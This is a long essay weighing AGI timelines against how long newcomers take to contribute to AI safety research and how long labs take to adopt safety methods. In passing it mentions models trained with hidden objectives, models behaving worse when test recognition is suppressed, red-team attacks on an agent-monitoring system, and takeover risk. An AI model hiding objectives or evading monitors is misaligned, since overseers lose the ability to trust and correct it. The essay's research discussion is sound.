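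Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues for a much slower path to AGI. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. In OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, the length of task that its systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmarks would predict. Google's internal data also show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest.

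Both findings could be correct. METR measured well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and Naam looked mainly at messy work at OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data. The main questions are whether AI can greatly speed up research while people still handle the messy parts, and whether it can then learn to do those parts too. METR says humans still control the research at Anthropic and most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting them. So it's quite possible for progress to double without an automated researcher being close.

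Better measurements may not settle this quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of publicly available models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. This seems about right for someone choosing a career. One redacted assessment of one company is not enough reason to treat 2027 as certain, but a plan that fails completely unless AGI takes ten years is now hard to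 defend.

### Why the cut-off date may fall before or after AGI

All these forecasts give the date of a capability, which may not be the cut-off date. A lab could hand over the design of its models to AI before AGI arrives, because a system could be excellent at AI research but mediocre at law or accountancy. In the AI Futures forecasts, a superhuman researcher comes before AI that can do all white-collar work. Once such systems run the research, a human with a better method would depend on them to apply it properly.

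80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that developers also have less time to check each model when the next one comes sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models. The company finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If a safety test takes six months to develop and each new model needs a new version of it, the test will always be several models behind. People could lose control of the process just because their checks come too late, without anyone deciding to hand it over.

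An outside researcher probably won't know when it has become too late to contribute, since even a company and an outside reviewer with access to its data can disagree about whether a threshold was crossed months ago. Anthropic set a threshold for dramatic acceleration of research, at about two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

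The cut-off date could also be later than AGI. The AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a slowdown has become more likely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to slow the growth of frontier capabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. By early December, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should include, and Anthropic had taken some steps on its own. If such efforts delay the decisive systems by two years, research will have two more years in which it can help.

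Ordinary bottlenecks might also slow development. METR saw no significant ones that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The deadline also depends on the kind of research. A new training method must be ready before the lab trains the decisive model. Engineers can add a monitor to a model that already exists, so researchers have somewhat longer to work on monitors. Evidence that a model is dangerous can be useful until people can no longer switch it off.

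### How long it takes to enter the field

A doctorate is the slowest common route. A student who begins one in 2027 would finish after most of the dates in the table above, but could produce a useful result well before graduating. Doctoral students at Stanford led the work on *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method that Meta used in a major model within a year. A student who joins a group already working on safety could plausibly publish something useful in the second or third year. Someone who spends two years on coursework and an unrelated topic will take much longer.

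Fellowships such as MATS are shorter. MATS fellows work full-time on research with an experienced mentor for about three months, and those who do well can continue for another six months or more. In recent rounds, MATS has accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, reported in 2025 that about 80% of fellows who finished before that year were still working on AI safety, based on their public profiles.

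This figure probably overstates the programme's effect, because anyone who beats nine other applicants has a good chance of finding work in the field anyway. The figure also counts people who stayed in AI safety, whether or not they produced research that labs use.

The three months also exclude the time before and after the programme. Candidates usually apply several months before it begins, and many have already spent a year or more learning machine learning. Afterwards, a fellow may need the extension to turn a project into a finished paper, and then has to find a job. A more realistic estimate, counting from the decision to apply, is a year to eighteen months for a successful candidate who already has the right skills, and two years or more for someone who has to learn them first.

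An experienced machine-learning engineer can contribute sooner. Daniel Ziegler said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2018 that he had left a doctorate at Stanford and prepared for about six weeks before OpenAI hired him to work on safety. In September 2019 he was the lead author of a paper that applied learning from human feedback to a language model, an important step towards ChatGPT.

So it is possible for someone who already has most of the skills to get a job or a fellowship place in the field within three months, but the typical newcomer can't. Ziegler had studied machine learning at a top university, and he applied when the field was much smaller. Even he needed more than the six weeks to produce a result that mattered, because the research itself took time.

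Hiring alone can now take longer than three months. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A senior professional went through eight interview stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations would rather leave a position empty for months than risk choosing the wrong person. Many of these cases concern operations or management, so they are weaker evidence about hiring for research engineers. Still, a person who plans to be useful by the spring should allow for some delay.

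AI may help a newcomer learn faster, because they can ask a model to explain a paper or write the code for an experiment. But it also helps everyone else, and people outside the labs can't use the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff find most useful.

### How long labs take to adopt a method

Learning from human feedback has the longest well-documented path to adoption. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip in which a simulated robot or game player did better. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

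Using human feedback to train a simulated robot to do backflips had no obvious use in a product. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used it to train larger models to summarise text, and people preferred their summaries to ones written by humans. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, the default model for its paying developers, and it released ChatGPT that November.

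Adoption therefore took about four years and seven months, or nearly five and a half years if we count to ChatGPT's release. But much of that delay came from waiting for language models to become good enough for anyone to want them as assistants. A similar method today would not face that delay.

Constitutional training, in which a model learns from written principles, went from publication to product much faster. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. Their model criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles, then compared pairs of answers in place of human raters on questions of harm. Three months later, in March 2023, Anthropic released Claude and said it had used this method.

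That number is somewhat misleading. The paper and the product came from the same company, which had probably been preparing both for a long time. A lab can start using a method before publishing it, so the interval from paper to product can be very short even if the research was slow.

Sparse autoencoders began to attract attention outside the largest labs. They break the activity inside a model into many "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a kind of programming error. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, of the London start-up Conjecture, published an early report on small artificial examples in December 2022. In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found interpretable features in real, though small, language models. Anthropic published similar results from a tiny model the next month, and in May 2024 it extracted millions of features from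 Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

Researchers still had to show that the method was useful for safety. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals or training data succeeded, and the team without such access failed. Anthropic first included interpretability in its pre-release alignment tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. When researchers suppressed features connected with recognising a test, the model behaved badly somewhat more often.

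Adoption took about two years and nine months from the Conjecture report. Other labs did not necessarily agree that the method was worth adopting. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority because the autoencoders had done worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests.

Debate is the oldest of these proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced it in *AI Safety via Debate* in May 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In a small experiment, the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

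Six years later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate with language models on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. This was encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story and the judges could check that the quotations were real. Such a check is harder to supply when the subject is a new design for an AI system. More than eight years after the first paper, no frontier lab is known to have trained a released model mainly by debate.

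One likely reason is that labs have not yet needed it. As long as people can judge most answers directly, simpler methods take fewer resources. This is a problem for anyone working on superintelligence alignment, since labs may ignore a method until they urgently need it. But it also makes the past eight years a poor guide to how long labs would take to adopt the method in an emergency, especially if researchers had already worked out the details.

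### Inside and outside the labs

Someone inside a lab can test an idea on the best models and talk to the people who train them. This must help, and the final step can be short, as it was for constitutional training, which took three months. But learning from human feedback also began mostly inside labs and took more than four years to be adopted, and debate, which began mostly inside labs too, has yet to be adopted.

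Labs have sometimes adopted outsiders' work quickly. The Stanford students' preference method appeared in May 2023, and Meta used it in Llama 3, released eleven months later. The method replaced a complicated training process with a simpler one, so Meta had a commercial reason to try it. Its safety benefit is less clear, because developers can use it to teach a model any preference.

Results from outside tests can reach labs faster still if the labs cooperate. METR's *Featured Research* lists assessments of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, as well as a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Labs are already waiting for results like these and can adopt them within weeks. However, METR has a reputation and agreements with the labs, which a newcomer would first have to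 acquire, most easily by joining an organisation that has them.

Researchers can also take their methods with them when they join a lab. Hoagy Cunningham was the lead author of the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders and co-authored Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet the following year. An outsider with a good result may therefore get it adopted either by persuading a lab to use it or by going to work there.

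These histories are too few to give an average, and they leave out the many papers that no lab used. They suggest that a method can take less than a year if it needs few resources and solves a problem labs already have, but can easily take three to five years if it needs several further advances.

### Lags compared with the forecasts

A short lag might be one year, with six months for an experienced engineer to join a lab or an established testing organisation and produce something useful, and another six for the lab to adopt the result. This requires luck and a problem the lab already wants solved.

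A medium lag might be four years, with eighteen months to enter the field through a fellowship and two and a half years for the work to be adopted, slightly less than sparse autoencoders took. A long lag is about ten years, for a student who produces the important result at the end of a five-and-a-half-year doctorate and whose result then takes as long to be adopted as learning from human feedback did.

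Most forecasters publish a median rather than a full set of probabilities. To compare them with these lags, suppose the event has the same chance *p* of happening in each year. The chance that it happens within a lag of *L* years is then

P(event before the lag has passed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

The median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system was a little over six years away, which implies that *p* is about 11%. A *p* of 2.1% fits both forecasts from the experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, a 40% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. For the AI Futures forecasts, the first column contains the forecasters' own numbers for the period before 2028, and the formula gives the rest.

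| Event and forecaster | Short lag (1 year) | Middling lag (4 years) | Long lag (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | Over 50% | Over 93% | Over 99% |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work, Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | 82–98% | About 99% or more |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | 11% | 36% | 67% |
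| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2% | 8% | 19% |

OpenAI gives no probability for its target, but March 2028 is just after the short lag ends and well before the middling one does.

The high numbers on the right of the AI Futures rows are the least reliable. If 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, that will be evidence that the forecasters were wrong about the pace, and their probability for 2028 should fall. Their forecasts also exclude a deliberate slowdown. The institute's experts answered before METR's assessment, so their numbers may be too low.

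Even with these corrections, whether a newcomer takes one year or four to contribute matters a great deal under most of the forecasts. On the harder Metaculus question, a short lag instead of a medium one reduces the chance of being late from 36% to 11%. Few newcomers can contribute within a year, but many could shorten the lag by one or two years by choosing a fellowship over a doctorate, or by working on a test that a lab has already asked for.

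## How a few years of lag change the expected value

If the harder Metaculus forecast is right, a newcomer with a four-year lag has roughly a one-in-three chance of being too late. The lag also shortens the time a newcomer has to contribute if they are in time, for example by leaving them two years before the cut-off date instead of five. Even someone who will probably be too late may turn out to have a decade. To compare a quick route into the field with a slow one, we need to calculate an expected value that takes all these possibilities into account.

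### Four factors

The probability that a useful result matters was the product of three factors. Multiplying it by the size of the benefit gives the expected value:

expected value of a result = P(product safety falls short) × P(the result is in time, if product safety falls short) × P(a lab uses it, if both of these hold) × reduction in risk if all three hold

Suppose a better monitor would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If each of the three probabilities is one half, the expected reduction is 0.0125 points, or one chance in 8,000 of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the research would save a million lives in expectation. So someone can think the research will probably make no difference and still think it is well worth doing, provided the multiplication is right.

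It is easy to get the multiplication wrong, because the factors are correlated, as the case of a lab in a hard race showed. The size of the benefit depends on the date too. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so a result that does get through may achieve more. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the two futures are equally likely:

| | AGI soon | AGI late | Simple average |
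|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety falls short | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| The result is in time | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| A lab uses it | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk, in points | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Product of the four | 0.0108 | 0.0126 | 0.022 |

The correct answer is 0.0117, the average of 0.0108 and 0.0126. Multiplying the averages gives 0.022, nearly twice as much. Taking the "if" clauses in the formula seriously prevents this mistake. The result arrives in time in 37.5% of the cases where product safety falls short, not 55%, because most of those cases are in the future where AGI comes soon.

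The averages can also be too low. For example, a frightening incident might both reveal that product safety is inadequate and persuade labs to adopt new methods within weeks. The safest approach is to do the calculation separately for each future and then add up the results.

### A worked example

Now suppose the cut-off date is 1.5, 3, 6 or 15 years away, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. These numbers are invented too. To isolate the effect of lag, hold the other factors constant and count only useful years, meaning years of research that labs can adopt before the cut-off date. If the cut-off date is *T* years away and the lag is *L* years, a researcher has *T* − *L* useful years, or none if *L* is greater than *T*.

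With a lag of one year, the expected number of useful years is

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.30 × 14 = 6.05

With a four-year lag, the two early dates contribute nothing, and the sum is 0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 11 = 3.8.

This treats a year of research in 2037 as equal to one in 2027, which is too generous to the slow route. As the field grows, other people solve the easier problems and each newcomer adds less. A body of work that grows by about a quarter each year doubles in roughly three years. So suppose the value of a year of research halves every three years. The value of the years between *L* and *T* is then

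∫ 2^(−*t*/3) d*t* = (3 / ln 2) × (2^(−*L*/3) − 2^(−*T*/3))

measured in years of research done today.

| Lag | Chance of no useful years | Expected useful years | Expected value if a year's value halves every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 6.05 | 1.97 |
| 2 years | 20% | 5.15 | 1.33 |
| 4 years | 45% | 3.80 | 0.63 |

Going from one year of lag to four reduces the expected value by 37% if every year counts equally, and by 68% if the value of a year halves over time. Some value remains in both cases, even though the slow route has a 45% chance of producing nothing. The 68% loss is large, and much of it comes from entering a more crowded field rather than from missing the date. If the value of a year halved only every seven years, which corresponds to growth of about 10% a year, the loss would be 52%.

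In the table, the whole lag is entry time. If the three extra years come from slow adoption instead, the researcher still starts after one year, while the easier problems are open, and the loss is only 36%. So working on a method that labs will be slow to adopt can be better than preparing for years to do work they would adopt at once.

These results depend heavily on the 30% chance that the cut-off date is 15 years away, which accounts for 4.2 of the 6.05 expected useful years on the quick route and 3.3 of the 3.8 on the slow one. Someone who takes the AI Futures forecasts seriously would give that date much less weight. If the probabilities are 30%, 35%, 25% and 10%, from the earliest cut-off date to the latest, the expected useful years fall to 3.5, 2.65 and 1.6, from the shortest lag to the longest. With halving, they are 1.48, 0.87 and 0.32. Increasing the lag from one year to four now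 reduces the expected useful years by 54%, or by 79% with halving, and the chance that the slow route yields nothing rises to 65%.

Using a single date would hide most of this. The median cut-off in the original example is six years away, which would leave two useful years after a four-year lag. The full calculation gives an expected 3.8 useful years, but it also shows that the person will quite likely have none.

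### An estimate for a whole career

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania attempted a full calculation in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The student was choosing between safety research and starting a business to give away the profits, so the answer is in dollars donated to GiveWell's recommended charities. By the student's figures, these charities can save a life for about $4,000.

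| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Cut in that risk for each doubling of cumulative research | 5% |
| Working years, from graduation in 2029 to AGI in about 2033 | 3.6 |
| Output compared with the average researcher | 30% for two years, then 70% |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |

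The career's estimated value was $13.6 million. To do as much good by donating, the student would have to give about $5.1 million a year. Those donations would total more than $13.6 million because the student discounts their value. If AGI goes well, it might soon have saved the same child anyway, and if it goes badly, the child might die regardless. With the 0.38% risk of extinction that superforecasters gave in a 2023 study, the required donation is about $2.5 million a year.

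The student had mistakenly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The AGI forecast was also three years older than the student had thought. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33, to around $450 million, and I don't think anyone should plan a career around a number that can change this much when one input changes.

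The 5% matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. It comes from a forum commenter who suggested a range of 5–10%, and the student says it is the parameter they are least confident in. Another commenter objected that the model ignores the possibility that safety research does harm. The student suggested allowing for a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which averages to an 8% cut. The commenter wasn't sure this was the right approach, and thought it more important to understand how past safety work had done harm.

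The model also ignores adoption time, counting research up to the day AGI arrives, though a result from the final months would probably be too late. With the student's figures, 3.6 years of work produce about 1.7 years' worth of an average researcher's output, most of it after the first two years. If labs take a year to adopt the results, the last year of work no longer counts, and useful output falls by 41%, to about 1.0 years' worth. If adoption takes two and a half years, the loss is 81%. A short career is especially sensitive to lag because the lost years are its most productive.

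### Average and marginal researchers

A simple way to value a researcher's work is to estimate what the whole field will achieve and divide by the number of people in it. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another calculation by an individual, uses this method. In its low estimate, the field adds 8.3 million years of life, or 830 years for each of 10,000 researchers. In its median estimate, the field adds 12.5 billion years, or five million for each of 2,500 researchers.

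Besides having an enormous range, this estimate gives the value of the average researcher. Someone choosing a career needs the value of the marginal researcher, which is the difference between the field with them and the field without them. If a thousand people would have a 10% chance of averting a disaster, five hundred would probably have well over a 5% chance, because they would work on the most promising ideas first, leaving less for the second five hundred to add.

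Suppose nobody knows whether AGI safety requires a thousand researcher-years or a million. (Olah's graph, which runs from the steam engine to P versus NP, shows at least this much uncertainty.) Then we can assume that each doubling of effort has about the same chance of solving the problem. Going from 8,000 researcher-years to 16,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes eight times as much work.

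If each doubling cuts the risk by a small fraction *r*, and the field has already done *E* researcher-years, then

cut from one more researcher-year ≈ *r* / (*E* × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × *r* / *E*

average cut per researcher-year after *d* doublings ≈ *d* × *r* / *E*

The average is therefore about 0.69 × *d* times the marginal value, or about twice it after three doublings and seven times it after ten.

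The same objection seems to apply to the Forum estimate, even though it starts from doublings. The student credits the newcomer with 1.7 researcher-years out of a total of about 15,000. The $13.6 million can be reproduced by assuming that the field as a whole cuts the risk by about 15%, or three doublings' worth, and giving every researcher-year an equal share of that reduction. If 15,000 is the amount of work already done, the marginal formula gives a little under $7 million with the same inputs. The correction halves the estimate, a significant change but much smaller than the uncertainty about the risk itself.

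Returns may not diminish smoothly. A team might need ten people before it can test anything on a large model, and the tenth would then add more than the ninth. A single researcher of unusual ability might also change what everyone else works on. These are reasonable objections to a precise formula, but a newcomer would need a particular reason to think they are the tenth member of such a team.

The number of people already working on the problem is also uncertain, because little of the field's work unarguably tries to align superintelligent AI directly, as *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, points out. If only fifty people work on it, one more adds 2% to the effort, rather than the 0.09% they would add to a field of 1,100. However, there may be so few because progress is hard, in which case each doubling of effort would also bring less benefit.

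The expected value also depends on whether someone else would have done the work. The student's 30% is a guess, which they support with figures from MATS. Applications to its fellowships were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of trained researchers working in the field grew by only 1.25. The gap suggests that the field can't turn every applicant into a researcher. But a successful applicant may still be easy to replace, since a programme with a long queue can fill an empty place. The 30% seems more plausible for someone who brings a scarce skill, or who leads a project that would not otherwise exist, than for someone who narrowly wins a fellowship.

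### Research that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that researcher-years are interchangeable, which we have assumed so far. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if the field gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange.

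Soares calls this a toy model, and the 25 years are not a forecast. He claims that the field is short of calendar time for certain kinds of work. Many people can study how current models behave at the same time, because one person's experiment need not wait for another's. But a new theory of how minds pursue goals may require somebody to find the right concepts, work with them for years, and train younger researchers who can see what is wrong with those concepts. Soares compares this to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought.

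When a project's work must be done in sequence, some years of lag reduce its expected value much more than others. Suppose, with the original four cut-off dates, that a project needs four and a half years of consecutive work after the lag ends. With one year of lag, it is ready after 5.5 years and has a 55% chance of being in time, because it meets the two later dates. With two years of lag, it is ready after 6.5 years and the chance drops to 30%, so the second year removes almost half the project's expected value. The chance is still 30% with four years of lag. Anyone starting such a project should work out which cut-off date it might only just meet.

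Soares also reports that researchers do not "stack". He tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to work toward the same goal, so that four times as many people would finish in about a quarter of the time, but none worked.

One reply is that nobody should have expected this to work. Even if a thousand people could build a power station in a few years, a million could not build it in a day. Good researchers also often lack the skill to coordinate a large project, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that coordinating one is impossible. Many small teams trying different ideas might work better, with somebody merging teams when there is a clear reason to.

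On this view, extra people improve the odds rather than the speed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred have about 63%. An eleventh attempt would add 0.9 percentage points, but a hundred-and-first would add less than 0.4. This assumes the attempts are independent. If everyone learned the same approach on the same fellowship, the combined chance of a hundred attempts could be much closer to that of a single attempt.

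It is also unclear how much of the necessary research must be done in order. If product safety is nearly enough, the missing work may be mostly monitors and tests, which many people can build at once. Where the work is sequential, a newcomer can build on some ideas that others have been developing for a decade. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who plans to spend years preparing and then start a new theoretical programme alone. It gives someone who can already contribute to theory a reason to begin now.

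### Which arrival date to plan for

Work that would help if AGI arrived in 2028 may be quite different from work that would help if it arrived in 2040, and one person can't do everything. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered the general problem in a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk.

Ord's main reason to wait is "nearsightedness". It is hard to see what form a distant danger will take, so early research may address the wrong problem or one that other people would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. Some work is better done early, though. Correcting a field's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort, and a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Another reason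 to start early is that some research has to be done in sequence, but Ord was least certain about this factor, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with research on specific risks concentrated in the decades after that. That was reasonable when a survey of experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Twelve years later, the same reasoning favors direct research, because most of the preparation period is over and there are powerful models to study. Nearsightedness is still a problem over shorter periods. For example, a researcher who spends three years improving monitors that read a model's chain of thought may find that the chains of thought no longer contain anything useful.

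Ord later added an argument, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, for doing more early research than the most likely date of the danger would suggest. We don't know when the danger will come, the amount of work on it is growing, and each additional unit of work does less than the one before. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so one more person would have made a larger difference.

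In the worked example, the amount of research doubles every three years. There would be about 23 times as much of it by a cut-off date 15 years away as by one 18 months away, so an extra year of research would matter about a twenty-third as much with the later date. If the value of a year depends on this final total, rather than on when the researcher does the work, going from one year of lag to four lowers the expected value by 70%. That is close to the earlier figure of 68%, which is reassuring because it's not obvious which version is right.

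The research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the idea that everyone should plan for AGI to come soon. It comes from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leverage here means the expected impact of an effort if AGI arrives at a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is.

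Forethought accepts that if AGI arrives early, the problem is more neglected and an AI takeover is more likely, so there is more risk to reduce. People who work on safety also have close connections to today's leading companies, which they might lose if China or a government project took the lead. But a later arrival gives the field time to train people, build organisations and understand the problem better. Progress is also likely to be slower once AI automates the research if AGI arrives later, which would leave more time to use human-level AI systems under human control.

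The note's more original point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of its authors separately estimated how the value of that future depends on when automation comes, and both put it highest for 2035. They thought a handful of people would be more likely to end up with nearly all the power if automation came in 2027, and that authoritarian countries would have more influence by 2045. One valued the 2035 future 29% more than the 2027 one, and the other valued it 54% more.

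This gives a threshold of about 30–50%. If a person could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point given a 2035 date, they have more leverage given an early date only if they could then reduce the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately plausibly meet this threshold, but funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, it tentatively recommends planning for even later dates.

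The percentages deserve little weight. The authors call some of their inputs "illegible guesses" and admit that estimates made on another day could have favoured the early date. But the distinction between people who can start immediately and people who can't is sound, and it matters a lot for a newcomer. Someone who needs two years to become useful has no leverage on a 2027 date, however neglected the problem is. In the worked example, going from one year of lag to four loses 68% of the expected value, and tripling the value of work before the two earliest cut-off dates raises that loss to only 77%. The increase is small because those dates leave so few useful years, even with one year of lag.

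In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early date, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against that possibility to betting on it.

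*Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from planning to real influence. The paper gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. Its guess is that when someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce results, that option remains the best about half the time once AI is considered.

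The 80% accounts only for the chance of being late. If the value of a given contribution also halves every three years, a five-year wait leaves 31% of it, and the two together leave about 25%. Ord notes that the field is more neglected now than it will be, and that this can matter more than the chance of being late. He replies that a slow project can be several times better than the alternatives. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity, but few doctorates are designed to grow like that.

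A commenter on *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on early dates for AGI. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They also argued that work aimed at an early date tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This seems right for much technical research. Somebody who builds a test for today's models will still have the test, some experience and better contacts if AGI comes in 2035. If it comes in 2028, somebody who chose a long course instead may not have finished in time to use the training.

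In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agreed that work aimed at early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio. A field can balance its work more easily than one person can. People who already have the skills are best placed to cover the early dates, which leaves students to cover more of the later ones. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the same conversation, describes choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a common mistake. A student would make this mistake by turning down an excellent doctorate only because they would feel foolish if AGI arrived in 2028.

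The student can at least estimate whether the doctorate is excellent enough. With the original probabilities, someone who prepares for four years instead of one has to become about 1.6 times as productive to make up for the delay, or 3.1 times if the value of a year halves every three years. If the 15-year date has only a 10% chance, these figures rise to 2.2 and 4.7 respectively. Researchers do differ by that much. In the Norwegian data behind the Forum estimate, the top fifth of academics produced half of all output, more than eight times as much per person as those in the bottom half. But for the delay to be worthwhile, the three extra years of training would have to cause a good part of that difference, and many of the people at the top would have been unusually productive without them.

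## Whether AI systems will do the safety research instead

Extra training is useful only if people still have research to do when it ends, and frontier labs plan to give much of that research to AI systems. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it wants to build an automated AI researcher partly because one could also work on alignment. Leike's plan at Anthropic is likewise for people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and then let it continue the work. The pseudonymous writer frmsaul calls this the labs' main alignment strategy in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026).

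Having AI systems do safety research is attractive because they could do it faster than people. If AI makes capabilities research several times faster while safety research continues at human speed, safety falls further behind every month.

Some people conclude from this plan that doing safety research today is a waste of time, because AI systems will soon redo it in a few weeks. Others think human research matters more than ever, because it will determine whether anyone can trust what those systems produce.

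### How much time today's work would save

If AI systems could do every part of safety research 50 times as fast as the present field, they would need about three weeks to repeat three years of its work. Averaged over the roughly 600 technical researchers of 2025, each person's three years of work would save the AI systems a little under an hour.

The three weeks could still matter. If labs had only two months between automating safety research and the cut-off date, three weeks would be more than a third of that time. But a career that saves one hour is hard to recommend.

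The figure of 50 is invented, and the result depends much more on the words "every part". If AI systems did 90% of the work at that speed and people had to do the other 10% at their usual pace, the speed-up for the whole would be only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5

and the human part would take up about 85% of the time. Anything that people did in advance to shorten that part would be worth a lot. So today's work may be nearly worthless or unusually valuable, depending on whether it belongs to the 90% or the 10%.

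### Tasks with a score and tasks that need judgement

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. "Normal science" has no single score, but experiments and mathematics can show that an idea is wrong. In "conceptual research", scores, experiments and mathematics don't help much, and people have to rely on thinking the question through, as they do in philosophy. Whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence about a superintelligence is largely a conceptual question.

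Safety research has more tasks with no clear criteria for success than capabilities research does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do something catastrophic if it had the chance, but they can't give it that chance. So they measure a proxy, such as honesty on a test, and somebody must judge what the result shows. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "fuzzy", and tasks like proving a theorem "crisp". They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

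Most projects involve both kinds of work. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses gives clear results, because each attack either works or fails, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for and what a success means.

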